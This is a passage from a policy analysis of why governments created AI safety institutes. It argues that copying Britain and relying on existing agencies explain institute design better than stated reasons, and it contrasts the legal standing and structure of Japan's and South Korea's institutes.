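Copying also explains why the institutes have so little power. Britain's institute had none, so governments that used it as a model did not have to decide whether theirs should have any. But they did not copy everything. For its first two years, Japan's institute had a name and mandate like Britain's but did almost no in-house testing, since hiring a hundred technical staff is harder than copying a name.

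A government may copy Britain because it shares Britain's worries, so copying does not rule out the stated reasons. But copying better explains features that a country's own reasons do not call for, such as a staff of exactly 200.

### Existing agencies, Washington and crises

Governments in a hurry use the agencies they already have, which explains their choice of host better than their stated reasons do. Singapore converted a research centre, France linked existing bodies, and the EU enlarged a part of the Commission that already dealt with digital technology. South Korea's institute began with eight people on loan from ETRI, the laboratory that houses it, and Japan's borrowed staff from its own host agency. CFG classed the Japanese institute as a new organisation, and its name and mandate were new, but its staff worked inside an existing agency.

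The choice of agency then affects what the institute can do, because a laboratory already has researchers and equipment that a coordinating office lacks. Stated reasons may still influence that choice, since most governments have several suitable agencies. France, for example, could have left its security officials out.

The claim that governments followed American policy fits the evidence less well. Britain dropped "safety" from its institute's name four months before the United States did. Japan and South Korea kept the word, and Australia announced an institute with "safety" in its name nearly six months after the American change. The United States has had more influence on joint work. Its technology agreements with Japan and South Korea include developing industry standards, and the network may have removed "safety" from its own name to keep the Americans involved, according to hey.paris.

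American policy can also push allies the other way. In August 2026, Ha Jung-woo, a senior South Korean official, warned that export controls on leading models could return at any time, citing the June order against Anthropic. He concluded that South Korea must keep building its own AI (Nam, 2026, *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks*).

Crises seem to explain how institutes grow more than why they began. All seven governments had set up or announced theirs before the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview alarmed officials in April 2026. Japan's decision to expand its institute also came before the alarm. Takaichi ordered the expansion the previous December, and the Cabinet Office's plan is dated 7 April, the day Anthropic announced the model. The order is easy to get wrong because Japan did later respond to models such as Mythos. In June it released a draft revision of its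 national AI plan with them in mind, only six months after adopting the original, according to Jiji Press' *Japan to Enhance Global Cooperation on AI Risks* (2026).

An earlier incident may have contributed. The Cabinet Office's plan summarises Anthropic's November 2025 report that a group backed by the Chinese state had used Claude to carry out most of a spying campaign. The governing party's committee also cited AI-assisted cyberattacks as a reason to strengthen the institute.

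### Japan and South Korea: similar reasons, different institutions

Japan and South Korea are the best pair for testing whether stated reasons shape institutions. Both governments argued that people must trust AI before a country can profit from it, and both countries have domestic developers that trail the American and Chinese leaders. Both governments planned small institutes and promised that these would not regulate. Kim called the Korean institute "a collaborative institution, not a regulatory agency", and JD Supra's *Post Election Japan*, a legal briefing, notes that the Japanese institute issues neither fines nor approvals.

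The governments nevertheless gave their institutes different legal positions. Japan's institute rests on a government decision. South Korea opened its institute in November 2024, shortly before parliament passed the law that gives it a legal basis (Stimson Center, *South Korea’s AI Basic Act*). The law's current text has separate articles for the institute, developers' safety duties, investigations and fines (Korea Legislation Research Institute, 2026). South Korean officials called the law the first in the world to impose safety duties on frontier AI (Jie, 2026, *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*). South Korea can claim to be the first country to do so, but the EU's duties began to apply five months earlier.

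The two institutes also work differently. South Korea's belongs to a laboratory that does its own research, and it opened with a consortium of 24 companies, universities and other bodies. Japan's is a small secretariat that has to satisfy twelve ministries and agencies and draws on five research and technology bodies.

The stated reasons don't explain these differences, because the governments gave nearly the same ones. Each government's earlier habits are a more likely cause. South Korean lawmakers had been working on AI bills for several years, so they had a law they could attach an institute to. Japanese ministries had relied on voluntary guidelines for business and gave their institute the job of improving them. South Korea may also have wanted to match European law, but Japanese companies sell in Europe too, so this cannot be the whole explanation.

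In practice the contrast is smaller than the two laws suggest. South Korea's science ministry, not its institute, enforces the law. Once the law's initial suspension of fines ends, the ministry can fine a company for refusing an inspection or failing to appoint a local representative, according to Cooley's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* (2026). The maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, a trivial sum for a large developer. ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy* (2025), from an American think tank that usually opposes heavy regulation, recommended that parliament give the institute explicit authority to test systems after their release. Japan has been moving towards a firmer approach. The Cabinet Office wants its institute to support government investigations under the AI law and to supply technical evidence that would help keep dangerous products off the market.

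### What eleven cases can show

Including Britain, the United States, Canada and the EU, there are eleven cases. Five reasons, each present or absent, can combine in 32 ways, so most combinations have no example. Adding the four rival explanations raises the number of combinations to 512. The cases are also not independent, since most of these governments meet regularly and read each other's plans. No statistical method can be used to estimate from these cases how much each reason contributed.

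A single case can still disprove a sweeping claim. The EU shows that a government can seek AI investment while also giving its institution power to fine developers. Canada and Japan show that a country can have excellent researchers but employ few of them in its institute.

Changes within one country are better evidence than comparisons between countries, because much else stays the same. If stated reasons shape an institute, it should change after its government adopts a new reason. In February 2025, British ministers began to stress security and added a team on criminal misuse to their institute. The American institute gained a duty to defend domestic companies after a new president took office.

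Japan is now going through a similar change. When ordering the expansion, Prime Minister Takaichi described AI as directly linked to both industrial competitiveness and national security. The Cabinet Office then asked ministries to lend the institute 13 officials, including three for AI security and defence matters and five for guidelines in industries such as healthcare and robotics. It also planned to use security clearances. In March 2026, one of the institute's six teams worked on security. By July, the institute had only three teams, including one for security.

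In all three countries, the institute's work changed while its host and its lack of legal powers stayed the same. We would expect this if a government's existing agencies and the institutes it copies mostly determine how it sets up its own, and its reasons mostly determine what it asks the staff to do. Ministers can change a work programme with an instruction, but often need legislation to change an institute's powers or host.

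A stated reason may also closely match an institute's design only because it was written after the design was chosen. The Cabinet Office rewrote the Japanese institute's mission two years after the institute opened, in the same plan that set out its expansion. Officials who have already decided to enlarge an institute will naturally write a mission that justifies the larger one. Japan's next step should be more revealing. The governing party wants the Cabinet Office to share control of the institute with the economy ministry, which would require parliament to change the law.
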